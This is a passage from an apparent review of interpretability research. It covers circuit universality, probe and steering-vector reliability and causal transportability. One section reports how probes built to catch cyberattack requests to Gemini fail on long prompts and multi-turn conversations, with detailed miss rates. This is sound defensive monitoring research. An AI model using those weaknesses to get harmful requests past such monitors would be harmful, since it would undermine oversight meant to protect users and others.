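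In their account, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and a few frequencies together single out the answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *P*, and the numbers of frequencies they counted in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs fit this well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the networks also represent the numbers the same way. They examined hundreds of networks, and one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. For each frequency, they analysed the inputs to all the relevant MLP neurons together. In both published networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc of midpoints,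 as the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock's version of this representation is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

One of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' MLP designs receives the two numbers side by side rather than added together. It produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. They count both shapes as the same family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

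The shared disc is good evidence against two entirely separate circuits. The shared abstract algorithm is weaker evidence, because it leaves room for large differences. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The networks' outputs also differed. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart. A value near 0 means that the distance alone almost determines the logit. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Predicting which sums are hard for a network would therefore still require knowing whether it is a pizza or a clock network.

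An unsuitable method of analysis can also make two algorithms look different. The usual analysis of modular multiplication showed every frequency at once, so earlier studies suggested that networks do it in a less interpretable way than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remain. The network turns multiplication into addition with a discrete logarithm, much as people once multiplied with log tables. The circular solution also appears outside transformers trained on number tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that adds with periodic features and trigonometric identities.

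Researchers have disagreed for years about whether tiny networks trained on a task with only a few thousand possible inputs learn the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues showed that a single small network computing XOR can contain many valid circuits, so finding different circuits in two networks doesn't show that they use different algorithms.

### When and where heads form

In language models, researchers usually compare one kind of component at a time. Trott's five axes for matching mechanisms across models are function, position, development (when a component forms), connections and region of weight space. Induction heads match well across models on the first four. They appear in models of many sizes, often at a similar relative depth and after a similar amount of training, and they work with a previous-token head.

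Trott tested position and development on these previous-token, or "1-back", heads, the simplest case available. The test used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size, at 16 checkpoints. Each model processed sentences from ten English stories. A head's score was the average share of attention from each token to the one before it.

In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention (attention to the previous token) appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their 1-back attention reached a higher peak.

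The heads' location was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. A researcher could predict fairly well when a new Pythia model would develop such a head, but would have to search the model to find where it was.

Any two curves that rise steeply at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Trott tracked the highest score in each model rather than individual heads, so one head could take over from another without affecting the curve. Tigges and colleagues found that heads do lose their roles in Pythia. Trott also notes that the scores measure where a head attends, not what it contributes to the model's predictions.

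*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) suggests that models can form some circuits at similar times but still differ in the circuits they use for other tasks. In three models with about a billion parameters each, induction and previous-token circuits all formed within the first 0.3–2% of training. Trott's figure of 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of Pythia's training run, is in the same range. But the three models' circuits for tasks that combine several steps differ between architectures.

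Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar circuits either. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and some non-transformer models. The models go through consistent phases of behaviour during training. This makes it easier to predict what a new model will do at a given stage, but the study did not look for shared mechanisms.

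### Heads and neurons in different model families

Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, are better evidence of a shared function. Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) found them in language models of different architectures and sizes. They also found that the heads' ability to count up relies on a common set of "mod 10" features, which relate to an item's remainder after division by ten. Their study goes further than Trott's test because it compares the information the heads use as well as where they attend.

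But finding a successor head in a new model wouldn't reveal everything the head does. Gould and colleagues describe these heads as polysemantic, meaning they also perform unrelated tasks, and those tasks could differ between models even if the counting is the same.

Some single neurons also recur across separately trained GPT-2 models. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), who found them, call them universal neurons. A recurring neuron is a narrower finding than a recurring circuit, because the neurons connected to it could still differ. Olah and colleagues wanted to address this by comparing the weights between features.

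*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares how much code-writing models reuse circuits across programming languages. The ranking from most to least sharing is the same across models, but the amount of sharing differs. A researcher could therefore use one model to guess which languages share the most in another, but would have to measure the amount in that second model.

### Larger models

Most of these comparisons used small models. The largest in Trott's experiment has 410 million parameters. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found differences between models at a billion parameters but did not test models of 70 billion or more. It warns that if the differences persist at that scale, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. The paper also suggests that models of one class may share a general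 pattern even when their exact circuits differ. For instance, small mixture-of-experts models might all build such circuits on previous-token heads, though this idea is based on a single model, OLMoE.

Circuit analysis has reached at least 70 billion parameters, the size of the two Llama versions that Pandey compared. The first detailed attempt at that scale in the universality debate is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), in which Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, turns knowledge of the right answer's text into the right letter on a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard methods still worked, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the answer. This is encouraging for the methods, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla shares a circuit with any smaller model.

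Some of the heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend to the label of the right answer. On ordinary questions, the researchers could compress the information these heads use into a much smaller space without reducing performance. Part of that information seemed to be an item's place in a list, such as "third option". Prakash and colleagues later found that Llama-7B tracks objects in boxes in a similar way, but fitting the same description is far from proof that the two models share a circuit.

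When Lieberum and colleagues included questions with random labels in place of A, B, C and D, their account only partly explained the heads' behaviour. Changing the labels should make no difference if the heads rely only on an option's place in the list, so they must also use something else, perhaps the identity of the letters. The original questions could not have revealed this, because with standard labels the third option is always C.

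## Probes and steering directions on inputs unlike their training data

Researchers found nearly all the circuits described so far using prompts they wrote or generated for the purpose. Requests to a deployed model are much harder to study this way. Circuit discovery usually relies on two candidate answers and a second prompt to compare against, and a user's request to debug fifty files of code comes with neither. Repeating the search on live requests would also take a lot of compute.

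Most internal evidence about such inputs therefore comes from probes and steering directions, which are simpler than circuits. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes the score *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation vector at one token and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples. The model has to compute *x* anyway to answer the request, so the probe adds very little computation. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

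A probe or steering result supports a weaker claim than a circuit finding does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give refusal as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer's activations, that layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If adding a vector at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but the model may normally produce refusals in some other way. Neither result identifies the components involved in a refusal or the steps they carry out. A probe can still be useful without that explanation, as long as it keeps working on new inputs.

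### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that this condition often fails. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. This is difficult because many ordinary coding and security questions look similar to harmful ones.

The probes were trained on activations from a layer halfway through the model. The 3,175 training examples consisted of 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations in which the harmful intent becomes clear only over several turns. None of these examples was long, and the harmful requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens each. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

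| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
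| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The first probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a long prompt dilutes the signal. If a harmful request takes up 90 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1, the average is 8.9 in a prompt of 100 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still divides the weight among all the tokens, and it missed 88% of the long harmful requests.

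The second linear probe is trained in the same way as the first, but at test time it uses the highest moving average of the token scores. This reduced the share of long requests missed from 99% to under 2%. The direction learned from short prompts evidently still responded to harmful requests in long ones, and most of the first probe's failure came from averaging over the whole prompt.

Taking the highest value makes false positives more likely on long prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score highly. This probe flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Another design that takes the highest token scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

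Kramár and colleagues prefer a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Trained only on the original examples, it missed 3% of the long harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. It missed a smaller share of harmful requests in long prompts than in short ones, but this doesn't show that length makes detection easier, because the long prompts contained different harmful requests and each had more windows in which the probe could respond.

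Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of the chips used for training.

The preferred probe still missed 26% of harmful conversations, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 29%. This isn't surprising, since the training data had only 41 such conversations, but it means that a probe can handle one kind of new input and still do badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to classify the conversations itself, though language models can also do worse on long inputs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short harmful requests and 55% of long ones.

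The best arrangement used the probe's classification in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

Testing on familiar data would not have revealed the difference between the designs. Kramár and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma-2 9B using ordinary classification datasets, then tested them on examples similar to the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The plain attention probe and a design found by automated search tied for the highest median AUROC, 0.983. On the long harmful requests to Gemini, however, the plain attention probe missed 88%, compared with 5% for the automated design.

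These tests are closer to deployment than most circuit studies. Some of the harmless prompts came from real Google traffic with personal information removed, and the results informed the probes that Google deployed. But Kramár and colleagues created the long prompts and the conversations for the study, so the miss rates do not directly measure performance on live requests.

### How reliably steering works

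A steering direction can fail on particular inputs even when they resemble the training data. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or behaviour, on chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They built and scored a vector for each dataset as follows:

1. Give the model a question followed by the answer that shows the behaviour, and record the activations at the answer's token. Do the same with the opposite answer.
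2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over the training questions. The result is the steering vector *v*.
3. On new questions, add λ*v* to the activations at the last token, using seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. For each value, measure the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer.
4. Fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the steerability.

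If the logit difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 as λ goes from −1.5 to 1.5, the steerability is 1. A negative value means the vector moves the model away from the intended behavior.

Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was A or B, or Yes or No, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training data. The label that was easier to steer towards differed between datasets. A vector's average effect is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular input.

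Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the system message or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, so behaviours that were easier to steer than others mostly remained so, especially in Llama. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation does not reflect this drop because it compares only the order of the behaviours.

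They also compared a borrowed vector with one found on the target prompts, as Rai and colleagues did with circuits. The borrowed vector tended to do better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. The relationship was weak. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the borrowed vector's relative success was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The result is still unwelcome, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

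Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may represent these behaviours similarly. Since both models' vectors came from the same questions, the correlation could also reflect how clearly the behaviour is expressed in each dataset.

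Later work partly supports the second possibility. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between training activations from individual questions point in similar directions, and when the training activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups. Researchers can check both properties before using a vector, but can't use them to predict which new inputs it will push the wrong way.

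### Using a change in the circuit as a warning

Developers rarely have correct answers for the inputs a deployed model receives, so they may not notice when it starts to fail. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose detecting such failures from changes in the model's circuit. Their Circuit Shift Score compares the circuit on familiar inputs with the circuit on new ones, and requires no labels for the new inputs.

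As in Sun's measure of circuit stability in language models, every edge *e* gets a weight. Papernotes' summary of *Inside-Out* gives the weight as

*c*(*e*) = E[KL(output without *e*, output of the full model)].

This is the average change in the model's output when edge *e* is ablated, which the researchers estimate with EAP-IG. The procedure is:

1. Compute the weights on inputs like the training data.
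2. Compute them again on a batch of new inputs.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of weights. Several measures are possible, and the most successful one compares how the two sets rank the edges.

Sun weighted edges by their effect on task performance, but the weights here depend only on the model's own output, so this method works without labels.

To decide how large a change should trigger an alarm, the researchers made 39 altered versions of a labelled image dataset, with effects such as fog, blur and cartoon styling. They set the threshold to the score of the version on which accuracy was closest to the lowest acceptable level. Labels are therefore needed only to set up the alarm.

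Peng and colleagues tested the score on vision transformers, which classify images. For each dataset, they used one model and checked whether larger changes in its circuit went with lower accuracy. The supplement to *Inside-Out* describes the test sets, and Papernotes lists the results:

| Dataset | What changed | Test sets | Rank correlation, Circuit Shift Score | Rank correlation, best existing measure |
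|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | From sketches to paintings, cartoons and photographs | 9 | 0.983 | 0.617 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital and patient, in tissue images | 34 | 0.807 | 0.273 |
| FMoW | Region and year, in satellite images | 10 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| ImageNet | Blur, snow, frost, sketches and newly collected photographs | 27 | 0.961 | 0.957 |

Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 34.1% over existing measures. This appears to be a difference of 0.341 on a scale from 0 to 1, since Papernotes gives averages of 0.811 and 0.470 over three kinds of correlation. Most of the improvement comes from PACS and Camelyon17. On ImageNet, a measure based on the model's confidence predicted accuracy about as well as theirs did.

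The 0.983 on PACS is less impressive than it looks because the nine test sets come from only three kinds of image, each randomly split into three parts, and parts of the same kind should have similar circuits and similar accuracy. The Camelyon17 result is more convincing because it covers 34 sets of tissue images, and existing measures did badly there. But confidence can work well on medical images. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a model's confidence closely tracked its drop in performance, and that detectable changes in the images did not always make performance worse.

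The score also takes much longer to compute than confidence does. For a batch of 32 images, an ordinary run of the model took 123 milliseconds and circuit discovery took 1,585. A simpler gradient method would be about five times as fast as EAP-IG. Because the weights are averages over many inputs, the score can indicate that a model is doing worse on a batch, but not which images it got wrong.

Circuits may also help developers choose between models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, find a separate circuit for each class of image, such as dogs or houses. A model scores highly if the circuit for each class stays similar across image styles and differs from the circuits for other classes. Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best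 measure based on the similarity of activations. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking approaches the correct order as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they support only with experiments.

There is much less evidence for language models. *Circuit Condensation* tests whether a circuit can predict which of the original model's answers are wrong, using the circuit's preference for one answer over the other as a measure of confidence. Across 11 combinations of model and task, circuits found after condensation training had a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original model. Keeping only the 70% of answers with the strongest preference raised accuracy from 0.781 to 0.911. The test covered errors on individual answers and did not examine whether a change in the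 circuit predicts failure on a new kind of input.

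## Formal conditions for carrying a causal finding to a new setting

Every study described so far tested a finding by running the model in the new setting. Nobody can do this for prompts that users haven't written yet. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, offers a partial substitute. It specifies which assumptions would let someone calculate an effect in a new setting from experiments done elsewhere.

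### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the evidence answers an easier question than the claim requires. They sort questions with the causal ladder, a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, the questions about refusal are:

1. Association: does *h* predict whether the model refuses? In symbols, does *p*(refusal | *h*) differ from *p*(refusal)?
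2. Intervention: does the refusal rate change if researchers set *h* to another value *h*′? The new rate is *p*(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)), where "do" marks a value that someone imposes instead of observing.
3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where a jailbreak got past the model's safeguards, what change to *h* would have made the model refuse?

Evidence from one level of the causal hierarchy doesn't settle a question at a higher level. Probes measure associations, while ablation and activation patching are interventions that measure an average effect over the tested prompts. Even a counterfactual answer covers only one run of the model, so no level by itself is enough to show whether a finding holds on new prompts.

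Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for claims about raw activations, because researchers know the weights and can rerun the same prompt with one vector changed and everything else held fixed. The output is the counterfactual answer. Their doubt is better founded for claims about concepts, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to the model representing a request as harmful.

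The estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it exactly. It is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Suppose a probe predicts refusal from *h* very accurately, and the estimand is the effect of changing *h* on refusal. The probe can't identify this effect, because an earlier layer might detect violent words and influence both *h* and refusal by separate routes, in which case changing *h* would not affect refusal.

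In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attributed this more to loose vocabulary, such as saying that a layer "encodes" something, than to unreliable results.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make a related complaint. They argue that researchers report a high faithfulness score as if it identified the mechanism. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that such a claim needs:

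- The chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- Patching doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.
- The metric reflects the property of interest.

GPT-2's backup name movers violate the second assumption, and the model can reach the same name by several routes, which casts doubt on the first. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu read closely had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a second sample of 30, but their coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal such a section.

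### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, noticed a similar habit in other sciences, where researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Their theory of transportability makes those assumptions explicit. It covers cases where researchers have run an experiment in a source setting but can only observe the target setting.

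Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect may differ there. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, weighting the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution gives the overall effect in New York.

To state when a causal finding carries over to a new setting, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They then make it a selection diagram by adding a selection node *S* with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. A missing arrow from *S* to a variable represents the claim that the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both settings.

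Let *X* be the intervention, *Y* the outcome and *Z* a set of properties, such as age, that the intervention doesn't affect. The separation condition is

*Y* ⊥ *S* | *Z*, *X*, in the diagram without the arrows into *X*.

The symbol ⊥ means that *Z* and *X* block every path between *S* and *Y*. In other words, once you know *z* and which intervention took place, learning the setting tells you nothing more about the outcome. The arrows into *X* drop out because the experimenter decides its value, so whatever normally determines *X* no longer matters. If the condition holds, the effect in the target is

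*P*<sup>∗</sup>(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*z*).

For a circuit, the symbols could mean the following:

- *x* is the ablation of the circuit, and *y* is the event that the model's answer reverses.
- *z* is a class of prompt, such as short or long.
- *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is how often ablation reverses the answer on prompts of class *z* in the original study.
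- *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*z*) is the share of class *z* among the target prompts. The star always marks the target.
- Σ<sub>*z*</sub> adds up the results for all the classes.

### A worked example

Suppose ablating a circuit reverses 90% of answers on short prompts and 30% on long ones. The study used mostly short prompts, but the deployed model receives mostly long ones.

| Setting | Short prompts | Long prompts | Answers reversed |
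|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% |
| Deployment | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% |

The circuit and its effect on each class of prompt are the same in the study and in deployment, but the study's 84% figure is off by 30 percentage points for deployment.

The calculation assumes that prompts within a class are alike in whatever determines the size of the effect, so that ablation also reverses 30% of answers on long prompts in deployment. Length is an effect modifier here, meaning that the size of the effect varies with it. But length may only be a proxy for the property that causes this variation.

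Suppose long prompts resist ablation only because they mention more objects. In the study, half of the long prompts mention five objects and half mention ten. Ablation reverses 50% of answers to the five-object prompts and 10% of answers to the ten-object prompts, for an average of 30%. If nine in ten long deployment prompts mention ten objects, the reversal rate for long prompts falls to 14% and the overall rate to 44%. Prompts of the same length could also differ in where the requested object appears in a list, which affected transfer in the entity-binding tests.

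Reweighting can also introduce an error. Deployment prompts might be longer only because the company adds a standard notice to each one, which mentions no objects and doesn't affect the circuit. The right answer would then still be 84%, but the formula would give 54%. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same problem with language skills as a stand-in for age, and show that the correct adjustment can't be determined from the recorded data. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can add the notice to their own prompts and repeat the ablation.

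The formula also requires results for every class. Suppose a fifth of deployment prompts are of a kind the study didn't include, and the rest are evenly split between short and long. The known classes contribute 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%. Ablation might reverse anywhere from none to all of the answers on the unseen kind, so the total lies between 48% and 68%. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the source evidence confines it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. Such a range may be enough for some decisions. This one would support a claim that ablation reverses at least 40% of answers, but not that it reverses at least 60%.

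*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption about classes less drastically, by letting each outcome's probability within a class differ between source and target by at most a factor Λ. When Λ = 1, each class behaves the same in source and target, and as Λ grows, the bounds approach the worst case.

The deployment mix is 40% short and 60% long prompts. With Λ = 2, the share of short-prompt answers that ablation fails to reverse can range from half to double its original 10%, so ablation reverses between 80% and 95% of them. On long prompts, the share that ablation reverses was originally 30% and can range from 15% to 60%. Across the whole mix, ablation therefore reverses between 41% and 74% of answers, instead of exactly 54%.

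Asiaee and colleagues also suggest reporting how large Λ must be before a conclusion fails. Here, the claim that ablation reverses at least half of the answers could fail at a Λ of about 1.2. With the study's own mix of prompts, the claim would hold until Λ reached about 4.5. We can't determine from the source data which value of Λ is realistic, but the calculation shows which of two claims is more fragile.

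### New inputs and new mechanisms

Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams suggest a distinction between changes in the inputs under a fixed mechanism and changes in the mechanism. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls the first cause variability and the second mechanism variability.

If a model's weights stay fixed and only the prompts change, the only arrow from *S* points to the prompt. In principle, the separation condition is then easy to satisfy if *Z* is the entire prompt. The prompt and the ablation together determine the model's output probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the prompt came from a researcher or a user.

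Users rarely repeat the researchers' prompts word for word, so the study has no result for most values of *z* that occur in deployment. Grouping prompts into classes solves this but requires assuming again that the members of a class are alike. Narrower classes make that assumption safer but leave more classes untested. For a model with fixed weights, transfer therefore depends on coverage, meaning whether the study included enough examples of every property that changes the effect.

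The intervention also has to stay the same. For mean ablation, this includes the average values that replace the original activations. Asiaee and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in medicine, where the treatment patients get in routine care may differ from the one in the trial.

Further training can change the function that any component computes, so without more information about a new checkpoint, *S* needs an arrow into every component. Pearl and Bareinboim note that such a diagram rules out any exchange of information between the settings. Studying more prompts on the old checkpoint wouldn't help, because those results can't establish anything certain about the new functions. Researchers have to collect evidence from the new checkpoint or justify the claim that particular mechanisms stayed the same.

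If developers freeze certain layers during fine-tuning, those layers compute exactly the same functions afterwards. But earlier layers may have changed, which may change the frozen layers' inputs, so a frozen attention head's effect on the answer may change too.

A weaker justification is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that differences between settings usually come from a few changed mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) explores this hypothesis. If it were true of post-training, researchers could find the few changed parts and keep their old results for the rest. The cue-following circuit is weak evidence for this, since attention in six layers carried most of the difference between two checkpoints. But ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the weights a little,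 and nobody has established in general how many of these adjustments matter for a given circuit.

The entity-tracking circuit from Llama-7B kept most of its faithfulness in three fine-tuned models, even though fine-tuning could have changed any of its heads. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives conditions for justifying a conclusion without a test. When those conditions aren't met, an effect can still stay the same by luck or for reasons that nobody has identified.

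A more serious difficulty is that the distinction depends on how the researcher describes the mechanism. A head's weights compute one fixed function of its input vectors, but the description is usually simpler than that function, for example that the head copies the name it attends to. On unusual prompts, the same weights may do something that doesn't fit the description, so the mechanism appears to have changed even though the weights are the same.

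In Pythia, head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover, but the scores for the algorithm's steps stayed fairly stable. A diagram with one variable per head needs an arrow from *S* to that head, while a diagram with one variable per role might not need one if other heads took over the role. A claim about roles can therefore carry over when a claim about heads can't, though researchers still have to check that some heads fill those roles.

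Long conversations complicate even the case of fixed weights. If researchers leave an ablation in place for a whole conversation, it affects the model's early replies, which affect what the user writes next. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights in the formula must then be *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*z* | do(*x*)), the mix of prompts that would occur under the intervention, which logs of ordinary conversations don't contain. If the ablation made users write longer messages, so that the share of short prompts fell from 40% to 20%, it would reverse 42% of answers instead of 54%.

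The earlier cases differ in where the arrows from *S* point:

| Case | What may differ | What would justify carrying the finding over |
|---|---|---|
| Name-completion and entity-binding variants | The prompts | Results for each class of prompt that changes the effect |
| Requests to a deployed model | The prompts, in ways nobody has fully listed | A sample of those requests, or a range wide enough to cover the unseen kinds |
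| Later pretraining checkpoints | Any component | A new test, or evidence that the relevant roles persist |
| Fine-tuned models, including those that follow misleading cues | Any component that training could alter, and often the prompt format | A new test in the same format |
| Separately trained and larger models | The components and the diagram itself | A match between the parts of the two models, then a test of their effects |

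The case in the last row is the hardest because Pearl and Bareinboim's basic definition requires both settings to share a causal diagram. Trott's axes of correspondence, such as function and position, are in effect proposals for which variables the diagrams of two separately trained models could share.

New evidence is easier to get for model checkpoints than in medicine, because anyone with access to the weights can usually repeat the ablation in the updated model. Transportability theory is most useful where a direct test is impossible, as with future users' prompts or a model whose weights outside researchers can't access.

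### Mechanisms combined in a new way

A target may also reuse familiar mechanisms in a new arrangement. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to this case and defines a property called circuit transportability. Its "circuits" are causal models of the data, not parts of a trained network. In each circuit, an ordered list of mechanisms produces one value after another.

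In their simplest example, the three inputs are digits. The output is computed from *X*<sub>1</sub> − *X*<sub>2</sub> in the source and from *X*<sub>3</sub> − *X*<sub>2</sub> in the target. Both settings keep only the last digit and add some noise. No statistical relationship between the output and any of the inputs is the same in both settings, so a method that looks for stable relationships would find none. But someone who knows that both settings subtract, and which inputs each one uses, can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to the target's inputs.

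The general definition uses a discrepancy oracle Δ(*i*, *i*′), which compares step *i* of the target with step *i*′ of the source. The oracle is 0 if the two steps use the same function and noise distribution, and 1 otherwise. The target prediction is circuit-transportable if the source data, the two causal diagrams and the oracle together allow only one answer.

Their larger example is the greatest common divisor. No single step in the source computes it, but the source has steps that take the larger of two numbers, take the smaller, and subtract. To find the greatest common divisor of 6 and 4, a target can subtract 4 from 6 to get 2, then subtract 2 from 4 to get 2 again. The next subtraction would give 0, so the answer is 2. A target that works this way is transportable because every step has a match in the source.

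If some of the target's steps have no match in the source, part of the error shrinks as the source data grows, but the rest shrinks only with more target data. In a simulation where the target's last step was a multiplication missing from the source, knowing the rest of the structure gave no advantage over learning that step from target data alone.

Researchers do not have the oracle in practice, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's algorithm tries the possible matches and keeps the one that best predicts a small target sample. They tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two digits, with remainders also available as a source step. After about 20 examples, it nearly matched a method given the true structure, while a method using only target data was still measurably worse after 1,000. The number of examples needed depends on the number of steps in the shortest suitable arrangement.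 For numbers from 0 to 9, their construction takes 30 positions using subtraction and 12 using remainders.

An induction head that appears at a different place in a new model is similarly a known mechanism in a new position. But the theory assumes separate, discrete variables with no hidden common causes, and the faster results relied on observing the intermediate steps. A language model's activations don't come divided into such steps, and finding the division is a large part of what circuit researchers are trying to do. The result also concerns predicting an output from inputs rather than predicting the effect of an ablation.

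### When nobody knows the effect modifiers

All of this requires knowing where the source and the target differ, as Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge of their method. This requirement is the main objection to applying the method to language models, because researchers usually learn which properties matter only after a circuit has failed. Few people would have guessed, for example, that mentioning a kiss or a necklace could affect how well a circuit for completing names matches GPT-2. Asiaee and colleagues note that data from the two settings can't establish that every such property has been accounted for.

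Researchers can search for candidate modifiers by comparing circuits traced for individual prompts. When Franco and colleagues did this, circuits from different prompt templates became easier to separate as the circuits were described in more detail, from components to edges to the signals that edges carry. Researchers who compare only components could therefore miss a modifier that is visible in the signals.

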